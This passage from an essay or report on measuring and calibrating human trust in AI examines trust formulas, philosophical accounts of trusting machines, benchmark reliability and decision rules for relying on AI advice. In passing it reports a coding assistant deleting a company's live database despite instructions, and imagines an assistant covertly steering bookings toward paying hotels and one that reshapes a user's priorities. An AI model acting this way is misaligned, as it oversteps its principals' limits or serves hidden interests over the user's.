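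The stakes are what X expects to gain, after allowing for possible losses:

S(m) = p(m)G − (1 − p(m))L

G is the gain if Y succeeds, L is the loss if Y fails, and p(m) is X's confidence of success given the planned monitoring. All three are X's own estimates. Confidence depends on the task as well as the trustee. In one of the paper's examples, $30,000 worth of a professor's supervision might give a student a 60% chance of finishing a dissertation but only a 5% chance of publishing in a top journal. The paper therefore proposes comparing levels of trust only within a fixed context, where the gains and losses are also the same.

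They then lay down two axioms. If X's view of Y's reliability stays the same, more monitoring means less trust. If monitoring stays the same, higher stakes mean more trust, where the stakes can rise only because X has come to think Y more reliable. The formula starts from full trust, 1, at zero monitoring. Each further unit of monitoring lowers the level of trust, t, at a rate of t^q ÷ S(m), so trust falls more slowly when X expects to gain a lot. The parameter q controls the speed of the fall. With q = 2, the solution is

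t = 1 ÷ (1 + I)

where I is the area under the curve 1/S between zero and the planned level of monitoring.

#### Claire's project

The paper's numerical example is about Claire, a chief executive who relies on her employees to complete a project. Success would bring in $150,000 and failure would cost $100,000. Without monitoring, she would be 60% confident of success, so her stakes would be $50,000 (0.6 × 150,000 − 0.4 × 100,000). The paper assumes that her confidence rises linearly as she plans more monitoring. She plans $65,000 worth of monitoring, which raises her confidence to 86% and her stakes to $115,000.

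On these assumptions, I is the natural logarithm of 115 ÷ 50, or 0.83, and her level of trust is 1 ÷ 1.83, or 0.55. Claire is fairly sure that the project will succeed but trusts her employees only a little more than halfway, because much of her confidence comes from her own supervision. If she had been 70% confident without monitoring, her level of trust would have been 0.62 with the same $65,000.

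The 0.55 depends heavily on q. With q = 1 Claire's trust would be 0.43, and with q = 3 it would be 0.61. Loi and colleagues would find the right q by asking Claire how much she trusts her employees at levels of monitoring close to zero. The measure therefore still requires a self-report of trust, though they present it as a more rigorous basis for measurement than the usual surveys.

The figure also doesn't show whether Claire's trust fits her employees, since it contains only her estimates. We could run the formula again with the employees' true chances of success at each level of monitoring. If they would succeed 70% of the time unsupervised, the second result would be 0.62, and Claire would trust them too little by 0.07. This comparison, which the paper doesn't propose, would reveal an error in her beliefs. It wouldn't show whether she plans the right amount of supervision, because it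 takes the $65,000 as given.

#### Intensity, breadth and scope

Loi and colleagues distinguish the intensity of trust, which they measure, from its breadth and scope, because each belongs to a different relation. Intensity concerns one trustor, one trustee and one goal. Breadth is how many people someone is willing to trust, and scope is how many goals someone trusts one particular party with.

One person might let an assistant draft letters, plan journeys and summarise reports, but check everything it produces. Another might use it only to convert units and never check the results. The first person's trust is wide in scope and low in intensity, while the second's is narrow in scope and high in intensity. Asked in a survey how much they trust the assistant, both might give the same answer. The distinction also affects what counts as improvement, because someone who overtrusts an assistant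 on one task could either check its work on that task more or stop giving it the task.

Experimental economists measure trust by the amount a player puts at risk with a partner in the investment game, where the player has no control over what the partner does next. Loi and colleagues reject this as a measure of the intensity of trust because the game does not allow monitoring to vary.

### Trust as efficient reliance

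Ferrario, one of the three authors, has since given this measure a practical justification. He says people expect three things of their reliance on AI. It should be appropriate, so that they follow the system when it is right and their own judgment when it is wrong. It should be efficient, so that they don't waste time or effort. And it should be calibrated, meaning that it rests on the system's objective capabilities. On this view, trust is a property of reliance that measures how efficient appropriate reliance is.

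Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he studies its documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions, and has an engineer build him an interface for inspecting it. His colleagues get equally good results with far less effort. In Ferrario's terms, Bob's reliance is as appropriate as theirs but less efficient, so he trusts the system less.

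Trust can rise in two ways, because the measure includes both monitoring and confidence. Bob might need fewer checks as he learns how the system behaves. Or, if his hospital requires the checks, he might do as many as before but with more confidence in the system. Checks that lower his trust now may also give him good reason to trust the system more later.

The account fits Bob better than it fits a careless user. Someone who follows wrong answers without checking them spends little effort, so the formula assigns a high level of trust, but this trust can't make appropriate reliance efficient, because the reliance isn't appropriate. Ferrario accepts that people can trust a system highly without good reason, so a high level of trust can't simply be the same thing as efficiency. His description of trust leaves out overtrust, which is one of the two errors that calibration is meant to detect.

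Ferrario would rather calibrate reliance than trust, because researchers don't agree on what trust is or how to measure it. On his account, as on the stricter standard of calibration, reliance is calibrated only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Experimenters can investigate this by changing one feature of a system and seeing whether reliance changes. But they still have to explain any change in reliance, and the explanation may have nothing to do with trust. Ferrario acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative framework systematically.

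### When low monitoring does not show trust

Taddeo, Loi and colleagues, and Ferrario all treat low monitoring as a sign of high trust. But people also skip checks because they are lazy, short of time or unable to carry them out. Ferrario and colleagues mention managers who have to delegate to new staff under time pressure, and a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures because the two share no language. Users of AI are often in the tourist's position, since learning enough computer science to assess a system would take more effort than it is worth to them.

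A hypothetical job shows how the accounts apply to such people. Suppose success gains 100, failure loses 100, and any checking reduces the payoff by 10. The last column uses the formula for intensity with q = 2 and assumes that confidence rises in a straight line, as in Claire's case.

| Person | Expected success without checks | Spent on checks | Layered account | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
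| Confident, does not check | 95% | 0 | Paradigmatic trust | 1 |
| Doubtful, has no time to check | 60% | 0 | Simple trust only | 1 |
| Confident, checks because a rule requires it | 95% | 10 | Reflective trust only | 0.90 |
| Doubtful, checks | 60% | 10 | No trust | 0.71 |

If trust is measured by intensity, the doubtful person with no time trusts more than the confident person who has to follow a rule, which seems to be the wrong way round. Gambetta's measure, in the second column, puts them in the right order but can't distinguish the two confident people. The layered account separates all four people but doesn't measure how far apart they are.

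Loi and colleagues address cases like the second in a note. They say that someone who relies on a trustee with a bad record because there is no alternative, and who has little capacity to monitor, can still have low trust on their account because low expectations reduce the level. Under their formula, this is true only if there is some monitoring. At zero monitoring the area I is also zero, whatever the stakes, and trust is 1. In the hypothetical job, someone only 51% confident would score 0.36 after spending 10 on checks and 1 after spending nothing. Their second axiom fails here too, because higher stakes can't raise a level that is already at its maximum.

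Elsewhere in the paper they accept that trust can be high where close monitoring isn't feasible, even if the trustor doesn't think the trustee is very trustworthy. That is consistent with treating trust as a property of an episode of reliance. It is less useful for calibration, because if someone had no chance to check the system, a better estimate of its trustworthiness wouldn't change their level of trust.

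Loi and colleagues could handle cases where people lack the time to monitor by making a small change to their formula, which uses the monitoring X plans. It could instead use how far X is *disposed* to monitor Y, which is what they say trust varies inversely with when they first state their idea. The lawyer who distrusts a summarising tool has no plan to check its summary, but she has the disposition, because she would check it if she had another hour. A researcher could test for this disposition by giving people time and an easy way to check, and seeing who uses it.

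Laziness is harder to separate from trust. A person who won't click once to see a source may trust the answer, or may not care whether it is right. Not checking is good evidence of trust only when the person could check easily and has something to lose from a mistake.

Heavy monitoring may also have causes other than low trust. Bob's hospital may require it, and a new user may check a system to learn where it fails. Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, cites cases from the philosopher Gordon in which one person seems to trust another while monitoring whether they comply. If these are real cases of trust, trust is compatible with monitoring, though people may often monitor less when they trust more.

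### Whether machines can be trusted at all

Many philosophers would say that none of these scales measures trust when the trustee is a machine. They hold that trust involves something beyond reliance, which is possible only if the trustee has a mind or is a moral agent.

Annette Baier, who began much of the modern debate in 1986, held that trust is reliance on another's goodwill. In her well-known example, Immanuel Kant's walks were so regular that his neighbours could set their clocks by them. They relied on Kant but didn't trust him, because his walks had nothing to do with goodwill towards them. (Loi and colleagues don't even count this as reliance, because Kant didn't share the goal of setting the clocks.) Richard Holton replied in 1994 that relying on goodwill isn't enough, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Holton held that trusting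 someone means treating them as a person whose failure could be a betrayal.

Other accounts require the trustee to have a commitment to meet. In Katherine Hawley's earlier work, the trustor must also believe that the trustee will honour the commitment, and Philip Nickel's earlier work requires the same belief about an obligation. A further group requires responsiveness, as when a friend has a reason to come through because they know someone is counting on them.

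In *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, a survey of the debate, Durán and Pozzi (2025) explain the difference by how people react to failure. It is appropriate to feel betrayed and expect an apology when a friend reveals a secret, but only to be disappointed when a light bulb fails or a car won't start. People do say that they trust their car, but Durán and Pozzi regard this as a figure of speech.

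*Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) sets out the argument that AI systems can't be trustworthy because trustworthiness requires the right motives, goodwill or moral obligations, and AI systems have none of these. On this view, asking whether an AI system is trustworthy makes no more sense than asking what colour a number is. This differs from saying that AI systems are *un*trustworthy, which would be a criticism of how they behave. Thomas Metzinger, who belonged to the European Commission's expert group on trustworthy AI, called the group's guiding idea "conceptual nonsense" for this reason.

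Most replies are objections to the first step. Ferrario points out that philosophers haven't agreed on a definition of trust between people, so no particular definition can settle what is possible with machines. He argues that applying a human standard to machines is a choice that needs justification like any other. This leaves both sides with a choice to justify, but it doesn't show that the critics chose badly.

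Zanotti and colleagues treat trust in people and trust in AI as two notions with a common core. In both, the trustee is reliable and the trustor is vulnerable if the trustee fails, but reliability alone isn't enough. Trust in people also involves moral obligation or motive, while trust in AI systems involves features such as fairness, transparency and respect for users' autonomy.

They defend the additional element with the example of systems that detect skin cancer, some of which matched or outperformed doctors in tests but did significantly worse on dark skin. The example is weaker than it looks, because accuracy for patients with dark skin is still a matter of reliability, and a success rate for those patients would show the problem. Respect for autonomy is a better example, since a system can be accurate for everyone and still leave people no say in decisions about them.

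They also doubt the layered account's claim that the absence of monitoring is enough to distinguish trust from reliance. They argue that whether people accept this claim depends on the account of trust they already hold, so the debate soon comes down to conflicting intuitions.

Viehoff tries to resolve this by asking which concept of trust would serve people best. He compares accounts on which only agents can be trusted with accounts on which objects can be too. The second group includes C. Thi Nguyen's account, which defines trusting something as relying on it without questioning whether it will hold, as a climber relies on a rope. On this account, Kant's neighbours trusted him if they had stopped questioning whether they could rely on him, so the two kinds of account imply opposite conclusions about the same case.

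Viehoff concludes that either concept would do for a community whose members all used it and knew what they meant. In practice people use the word "trust" in different ways, and he finds the main arguments against trust in machines indecisive in that situation. He adds that the critics have overlooked a drawback of their view: if machines are not the kind of thing one can trust, they are not the kind of thing one can distrust either, so people lose a familiar way of expressing suspicion about them.

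Even if the critics are right, people could still match their reliance to a system's reliability, because an expectation of success involves neither goodwill nor commitment. The critics could call it "expected reliability" instead of trust, but user A's expectation would still be 21 points too high on unusual questions. Gambetta's measure would also still apply, as would Castelfranchi and Falcone's if willingness were replaced with a belief about what the machine will do.

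Betrayal and blame would no longer apply, at least as attitudes towards the machine. A person whose navigation app sends them down a closed road could be disappointed in the app but would have to direct any resentment at the people responsible for it. Nickel's more recent account of medical AI makes a similar division but keeps the word "trust". As Viehoff describes it, doctors give a system discretion over something that matters and expect it to serve its purpose, while the designer is responsible for its failures.

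Calibration is simpler in one respect when the trusted party does not respond to being trusted. Falcone and Castelfranchi note that trusting a person can make them try harder, so trust changes the trustworthiness it is supposed to match. If a system performs the same whether or not its user trusts it, the user has a fixed level of trustworthiness to match. But a user who expects a machine to try harder, as a loyal friend would, will overestimate it exactly when it needs help.

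## What an AI system's degree of trustworthiness is

The accuracy figures in the hundred-question example, 95% on routine questions and 60% on unusual ones, were assumptions. Nobody can look up such figures for a real assistant. A user has at best a record of past cases, and the obvious summary of it is Taddeo's success ratio, past successes divided by past attempts. But trust is an expectation about the next case, so someone first has to decide which past cases resemble it.

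### Which past cases count as similar

Suppose an assistant has translated 200 documents, 184 of them well, and its user now needs a Portuguese lease translated. The assistant's success rate is 92% over all documents, but it might be 85% for legal documents and 96% for Portuguese ones, and the record might include only three Portuguese leases. The new lease belongs to all these classes, so the rate for any of them could reasonably be taken as the assistant's trustworthiness for the job. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Documents in a narrower class are more like the new one, but there are fewer of them to learn from.

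We usually assume that a person who can do a hard thing can also do similar, easier things. This assumption often fails for AI. The *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that a Google model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time. People are right 90.1% of the time, according to R&D World's account of the survey. The two models may be different, but few people who heard about the medal would have guessed that AI had trouble reading clocks.

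Experts can misjudge similarity too. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of work at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how 22 language models performed on a set of hard science questions. The question writers had labelled the questions by difficulty, but the labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. NIST adds that the labels may be inaccurate even for humans. A user's sense of which tasks are easy or hard may likewise have little to do with where the assistant fails.

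Being able to tell which of a model's answers are likely to be correct can be more useful than high average accuracy. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi and Miller, 2020) describes a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its correct answers are concentrated in cases of a recognisable type, people who know the pattern can rely on it for those cases. Suppose it is right in 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other half. Someone who can tell the halves apart can follow the model in the first and choose the other answer in the second. The paper concludes that trusting a model to be correct depends on whether the user can distinguish its correct cases from its incorrect ones, not on its general performance.

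### How much twenty trials show

Suppose a user tries an assistant on 20 tasks of one kind and it succeeds on 18. Its success rate so far is 90%, but a somewhat better or worse assistant could easily have produced the same record. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true rate in, say, 95% of repeated samples.

The usual textbook formula works badly for short records. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that its intervals captured the true rate less often than they should. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend either a Bayesian method or the Wilson interval, which for a success rate p over n trials runs between the two values of

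(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The difference from the textbook formula is largest for short and nearly perfect records:

| Record | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 77% to 103% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% to 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 180 of 200 | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |

So 18 successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 97%. (The more cautious Clopper-Pearson method gives 68% to 99%.) If one user expected 75% from this assistant and another expected 95%, the record wouldn't show which of them was miscalibrated. It also wouldn't show that the assistant was better than a person who gets 75% of these tasks right alone.

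Dividing the record by type of task increases the uncertainty. Suppose 12 of the 20 tasks were routine and 8 were unusual, and both failures were among the unusual ones. The Wilson intervals are 76% to 100% for routine tasks and 41% to 93% for unusual ones. The assistant may well be worse at unusual tasks, but if it were equally good at both, both failures would still fall among the unusual ones about 15% of the time. A user who wants trust with good resolution needs many more than twenty trials.

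These calculations also assume that the trials are independent. Twenty questions about one contract are weaker evidence than one question about each of twenty contracts, because a badly scanned page or an odd layout could affect all twenty answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that both the textbook formula and a standard correction for related questions like these gave unreliable intervals when there was little data.

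### Benchmark scores and results in use

Most users will not run hundreds of trials themselves, so they turn to benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions developers use to compare models. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Estimates of accuracy on the wider range have a larger margin of error because the benchmark contains only a sample of that range. In NIST's analysis, some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider range, so the higher score was no reason to expect better answers to similar questions.

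The tasks used to test an AI system may not resemble what people do at work at all. R&D World, citing the Stanford survey, reports that nearly half of the evaluations in medicine used exam-style questions instead of real patient data, and only 5% used real clinical data. A doctor who reads that a model passed an exam learns little about how it handles a patient's incomplete notes.

Some scores are also too high because benchmark questions leaked into a model's training data, so the model can score well on them without being able to answer new ones. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that a programme NIST announced in July 2026 therefore tests models on data that developers cannot see. This removes one source of inflation, but the hidden questions may still differ from a particular user's work.

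Even an accurate average leaves out much of what a user needs to know. In NIST's analysis, models averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Results for each table problem tended to be consistent, and more of the variation was between problems. The models were less consistent when given the same argument again. A user could learn which table problems the models tend to get wrong, but experience would help less in predicting the next error on an argument.

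*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of this difference for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files. If an agent attempts the same task several times and succeeds in a proportion p of the runs, its consistency on the task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. An agent that always completes nine tasks out of ten and never completes the tenth has a success rate of 90% and a consistency of 1. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each task has the same success rate, but its consistency is 0.64. The first agent is easier to trust correctly, since its user can learn which task it fails and do that one themselves.

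Rabanser and colleagues also measure whether an agent still succeeds when the user rephrases a request, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much harm it does when it breaks a rule. They keep harm out of their overall score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does something catastrophic the other 1% would look good on average. One of their examples is Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

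In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases. But the overall reliability score weights its parts equally and includes whether an agent takes similar steps and incurs similar costs each time. Someone who only wants a correct answer may not care about either, so for that person reliability may have improved more or less than the score did.

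### When the developer updates the model

A long record can also be misleading if the developer changes the system. Suppose an assistant has answered 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, which suggests a true rate between 88% and 92%. The developer then replaces the model, and the new version gets 14 of its first 20 questions right. The combined rate is still about 90%, but the new version's own record suggests a true rate between 48% and 85%, so combining the records hides a probable decline. Many updates change little, though, so discarding the old record after every update would waste useful evidence.

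Updates can also make users expect too little. Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, point out that people who know an older version may not realise what a newer one can do, such as making payments or imitating the user's voice on the phone. They would then underestimate both how useful the assistant is and how much damage it could do. A NIST report of March 2026 describes a growing need to monitor AI systems in real-world settings after release. The most useful information for a user might be the date from which a record applies.

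### Competence and alignment

So far, success has meant doing the task well. Manzini and colleagues, who work for Google, which develops assistants, argue that trust in an assistant is justified only if the assistant also serves the user's values and interests. They call these requirements competence and alignment, and apply both to developers, who need the skill to build a capable and aligned assistant and the motives and commitments to do so.

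In their example, a user thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend who books holidays to suit them, but its developer designed it to favour airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. If success means a valid booking, with real flights and the right dates, this assistant might still score 98%.

One could answer that the measure is too lenient, and count a booking as a success only if the user would have chosen it after seeing all the options. That is closer to what trustworthiness should mean, since it includes doing the task as the user needs it done. Suppose that by this stricter measure the assistant succeeds on 60 bookings in 100, and a rival with no paid placements also succeeds on 60 because its search is poor. The 60% rate may be good enough for predicting whether either one's next booking will succeed under the same arrangements.

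It is no longer enough when circumstances change. If more hotels start paying, the first assistant will get worse for its users without becoming less competent. A better search would improve the rival, but it might only help the first assistant find paying hotels faster. Multiplying a competence score by an alignment score wouldn't distinguish the two assistants, because 0.95 × 0.6 equals 0.6 × 0.95.

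Users also have much less evidence about alignment than about competence. They soon notice a booking for the wrong day, but they rarely see the better hotel that the assistant left out. Manzini and colleagues therefore want evidence from the assistant's design, the developer's practices and outside regulators or auditors. They accept that such evidence can signal trustworthiness but not prove it. A user may still learn more about paid placements from it than from a thousand successful bookings.

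### Trust caused by trustworthiness

A user's trust can match all this evidence by luck. Under Jacovi and Miller's stricter standard from the first chapter, trust is *warranted* only if the system's trustworthiness causes it. They define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", meaning whatever the user expects the system to uphold, such as giving correct answers or protecting privacy. A system can uphold one contract and break another, and evidence about one may be irrelevant to the other.

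They give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. The interface doesn't cause the model's accuracy, though polished interfaces and good models tend to go together because a large budget pays for both. If someone secretly made the model worse, the interface would look the same and the user would trust the model as much as before. This trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails the user.

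Jacovi and Miller suggest an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, handicap the system or replace it with one that is always right, and measure trust again. They propose that the size of the change in trust indicates the level of warranted trust.

Trust based on a leaked benchmark would fail this test, because a developer could make the model worse at new questions without lowering its score on the memorised ones.

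People need a chance to notice a change in a system's accuracy before their trust can reflect it. Suppose researchers lower the accuracy from 90% to 60% and show each participant ten answers. About 17% of participants will still see eight or more correct answers, so their trust may stay high for good reason. They would look the same as participants whose trust stays high because they ignore the answers.

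The size of the change in trust is also a poor measure of calibration. If accuracy falls from 90% to 80% and a user's expectation falls from 90% to 30%, the system's trustworthiness has caused the drop in expectation. By Jacovi and Miller's measure, this user has more warranted trust than someone whose expectation falls to 80%, even though the second user is much better calibrated. The experiment can show that trust responds to the system, but checking whether it responds by the right amount requires a separate comparison of expectation with accuracy.

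### When there is no settled right answer

All these measures assume that someone can eventually say whether the system was right. In 2026 Michaela Benk and Kacper Sokol questioned this assumption in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*. They accept trust calibration for well-defined problems but think researchers apply it far too widely.

In one thought experiment, a hiker in unfamiliar country comes to a fork in the trail. Fog hides both paths and a thunderstorm is approaching. An AI tool recommends the left path because, as it correctly states, that path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury.

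The tool was right about the distance, so by the usual standard the hiker's trust was justified. But Benk and Sokol think the quality of the decision depended on other things. Instead of following the tool, the hiker could have waited for the fog to clear, turned back or called someone more experienced. A measure of trust in the tool can't show whether following it was a good way to deal with the uncertainty.

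Benk and Sokol use decision theory's distinction between small-world and large-world problems. In a small-world problem, a person knows the options and possible outcomes, and knows or could find out the probabilities. In a large-world problem, some of these are unknown and can't be found out, or the person's goals are unsettled. Leonard Savage, whose work underlies much of modern decision theory, thought it "ridiculous" to apply the theory to large-world problems. According to Benk and Sokol, trust calibration needs a small world because it requires a correct answer, a fixed set of options and a stable standard of success.

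Benk and Sokol's hiking case is weaker than their general argument. The tool was trustworthy for finding the shorter path, but the hiker relied on it to find a good path in a storm. Lee and See would call this poor functional specificity, a failure that the theory of calibration already covers. Benk and Sokol also acknowledge that a bad outcome doesn't prove a bad decision, though they expect most people to find it absurd to call the choice successful.

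They also discuss a reply from decision theory, that calibration may only need a better formalisation. Guo and colleagues, for example, measure reliance against the choice an ideally rational person would make, given the probability and value of each outcome. In the hiker's case, suppose the left path takes 30 minutes and carries a 5% risk of a bad fall, while the sheltered path takes 50 minutes and carries a 1% risk. If the hiker would walk an extra 1,000 minutes to avoid a fall, the left path counts as 80 minutes (30 + 0.05 × 1,000) and the sheltered path as 60 (50 + 0.01 × 1,000). The reply might then be that the tool's recommendation was wrong for the hiker's real problem.

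Benk and Sokol answer that decision theory works only once somebody has defined the problem. They are right, but the definition needn't be exact. If the times and the hiker's dislike of falling stay the same, the right-hand path is better whenever the left-hand one's risk of a fall is more than 2 percentage points higher. The hiker can often judge that without knowing either risk precisely. Decision theory helps less if the hiker never thinks of waiting, or has no idea how much time avoiding a fall is worth.

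The most serious part of the argument concerns systems that change what people want. Suppose someone asks an assistant about a job offer, and it keeps returning to the salary until salary is what the person cares about most. Its advice to accept was excellent by the person's new priorities but poor by their old ones. We can't automatically prefer the old priorities, because good advice from a friend also changes people's minds. But until someone chooses which priorities to judge the advice by, the assistant has no single success rate that trust could match.

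Most everyday uses of assistants have a part that calibration fits, though its size varies:

| Use | What trust can match | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing a meeting | Whether the words are right | Very little |
| Booking a flight | Whether the date, airport and price are as requested | How much a shorter journey is worth |
| Considering a job offer | Whether figures for tax and notice periods are correct | Whether to want the job |
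| Planning a parent's care | Whether the parent qualifies for a benefit | What the family can ask of each other, and options nobody has raised |

Benk and Sokol write that people increasingly use AI in large-world settings. That seems right about personal advice, but even there some questions have answers, and a wrong tax figure could lead someone to a decision they regret. It makes more sense to calibrate trust on those questions than to give up on calibrating it for the whole conversation. The danger is that a user who finds an assistant accurate on tax will also defer to it on whether to take a job.

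### Responsiveness as a further aim

For the unsettled part, a designer can aim for something other than well-calibrated trust. Mehrotra and colleagues summarise a 2023 argument by Erin Chiou and John Lee (of Lee and See) that research on calibration neglects the relationship between people and increasingly capable machines. Chiou and Lee see the goal as supporting a process of trusting in which the machine responds to the person, rather than maximising or calibrating trust. They think this responsiveness may matter more than reliability once people work alongside a machine instead of supervising it, especially when goals conflict.

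*Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, a later paper by Chiou and Jessica Lee, defines responsivity as the ability to anticipate what would be useful and provide it in varied situations. A responsive machine has the resources for its task and warns people in time when it lacks them. It detects when a person has missed a signal, makes clear who is doing what, and tracks changes in its surroundings. The hiker's tool could have mentioned the storm and asked whether speed or shelter mattered more, which would have helped the hiker more than a more accurate map.

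Their last criterion is harder to reconcile with Manzini and colleagues' account because it requires the machine to put shared goals, such as a military commander's, ahead of its user's goals. A soldier might reasonably accept this, but a customer whose assistant put its developer's goals first would have the holiday problem again. Mehrotra and colleagues argue that designers need to study people's values and conflicts before they can make machines much more responsive.

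The criteria are also preliminary. Chiou and Jessica Lee had found support for them in earlier research but had not yet turned them into a rating scale and tested it on people. Even with a good scale, people would still need to calibrate their trust, because responsiveness affects trust. Manzini and colleagues cite evidence that responsive, human-like behaviour tends to make people trust machines more and can make up for low reliability in users' eyes. An assistant that asked the hiker thoughtful questions and then misread the map might be harder to doubt than one that only gave directions.

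## From a degree of trust to a decision to rely or check

A user who knows that an assistant gets 95% of routine questions right still has to decide whether to rely on its next answer or check it. Relying on a system in proportion to its trustworthiness works for some decisions but leads to avoidable mistakes in many others. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, notes that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate for accepting a system's suggestions. No single rate could be correct, because the right decision also depends on how good the user is at the task, how much harm an error would do, and how much effort a check takes.

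### Following an answer or rejecting it

Suppose a user must either follow the assistant's answer or give their own, and both take the same effort. The best rule is to follow the assistant whenever it is more likely to be right than the user. In the hundred-question example, the user would follow it on routine questions, where it is right 95% of the time and the user 70%, but not on unusual ones, where it is right 60% of the time and the user 75%.

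| Policy | Routine right | Unusual right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| Never follow | 42 | 30 | 72 |
| Follow only on routine questions | 57 | 30 | 87 |
| Follow a random 81% of all answers | 54.2 | 25.1 | 79.3 |
| Follow a random 95% of routine and 60% of unusual answers | 56.3 | 26.4 | 82.7 |

The last two policies are forms of proportional reliance. Someone who follows 81% of answers because the assistant is right 81% of the time does worse than someone who always follows, since each random rejection swaps an 81% chance of being right for a 72% chance. Matching the rate to each type of question helps, but the user still rejects some routine answers and accepts most of the unusual ones for no good reason.

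Both figures apply when the random choice is independent of who is right. A user who rejected only the answers that looked wrong might do much better, or much worse if their instincts were bad. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the possible range. If an AI system answers two-thirds of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a person follows it on two-thirds of the set, the person's accuracy could be anywhere from 33% to 100%.

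Psychologists call proportional choice of this kind probability matching. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) includes it among seven models of how people might combine their own judgment with a machine's. Participants judged whether images of random dots were mostly blue or mostly orange, with help from an aid that was right 93% of the time. In the "best decides" model, people defer to the aid if it is better than they are and otherwise ignore it. In the "coin flip" model, they settle each disagreement at random. The participants' results came closest to the two least efficient of the seven models, and *Benchmarking automation-aided performance in a forensic face matching task* (2024) reports much the same for people comparing faces. Both studies compared scores with the models' predictions, so they don't show that anyone actually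 settled disagreements at random.

People's results come closer to the best possible when their aids are less reliable. *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* (2018), a thesis that compared aids of 60%, 85% and 96% reliability, explains that this is only because the best way to use a nearly worthless aid is to ignore it. Someone who relied on an aid in proportion to its reliability would instead follow the 60% aid more often than not.

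#### Judging the decision by its chances

A user who follows the advice on every routine question will accept three wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, cites a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. By that definition, accepting the three wrong answers is over-reliance.

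*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) objects that this sort of definition leads to contradictions. If a person with an AI system does better than the person alone but worse than the system alone, the person seems to have relied on it too little. Yet researchers who count errors in such experiments often find that most came from accepting wrong advice, and conclude that people relied on it too much. The paper instead judges people against what an ideally rational person would do with the same information. By that standard, accepting the three wrong answers was a mistake only if something could have warned the user. This is the better standard for advising users, who have to choose before they know the answer.

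A user who knows more than the type of question can do better than 87. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) gives a rule for systems that state their confidence. The user should start relying on the system at the stated confidence where it is as likely to be right as the user. For example, if answers marked 90% are right only 75% of the time, a user who would be right 75% of the time alone should start relying on the system at 90%.

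The threshold also depends on how much effort it takes to answer alone. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) models a user who either accepts a recommendation or solves the problem, whichever has the higher expected value after subtracting the effort of solving it. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one loses 1, and the effort of solving the problem subtracts 0.5. A user who never makes mistakes gets 0.5 by solving it. Accepting an answer that is 75% likely to be right is also worth 0.5 (0.75 − 0.25), so even this user should accept any answer that is more than 75% likely to be right.

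### Averaging two estimates

Graded reliance makes more sense when the answer is a number, because the user can then settle on a figure between the two estimates. Suppose a user and a system both estimate the cost of a repair. Neither tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent. If the user gives the system's estimate a weight w and their own a weight of 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

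w²σₛ² + (1 − w)²σᵤ²

where σₛ and σᵤ are the standard errors of the system and the user, roughly the typical size of their misses. The variance is smallest where its derivative, 2wσₛ² − 2(1 − w)σᵤ², equals zero. Solving for w gives

w = σᵤ² ÷ (σᵤ² + σₛ²)

With standard errors of 20 for the user and 10 for the system, the weight on the system is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. If the user's estimate is $500 and the system's is $400, the best combined estimate is $420. Its standard error is about 8.9, lower than that of either estimate alone. Splitting the difference would give a standard error of 11.2, so the user would do better to use the system's estimate alone than to average the two equally.

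Here reliance is proportional to precision, defined as one divided by the variance. The system is four times as precise as the user, so it gets four times the weight. But the user's precision matters as much as the system's, so a specialist with a standard error of 5 should give the same system a weight of only 0.2.

The best weight also depends on whether the errors are independent. If the user and the system worked from the same outdated price list, they would tend to err in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the best weight on the system in the first example rises from 0.8 to 1, and the user's estimate adds nothing.

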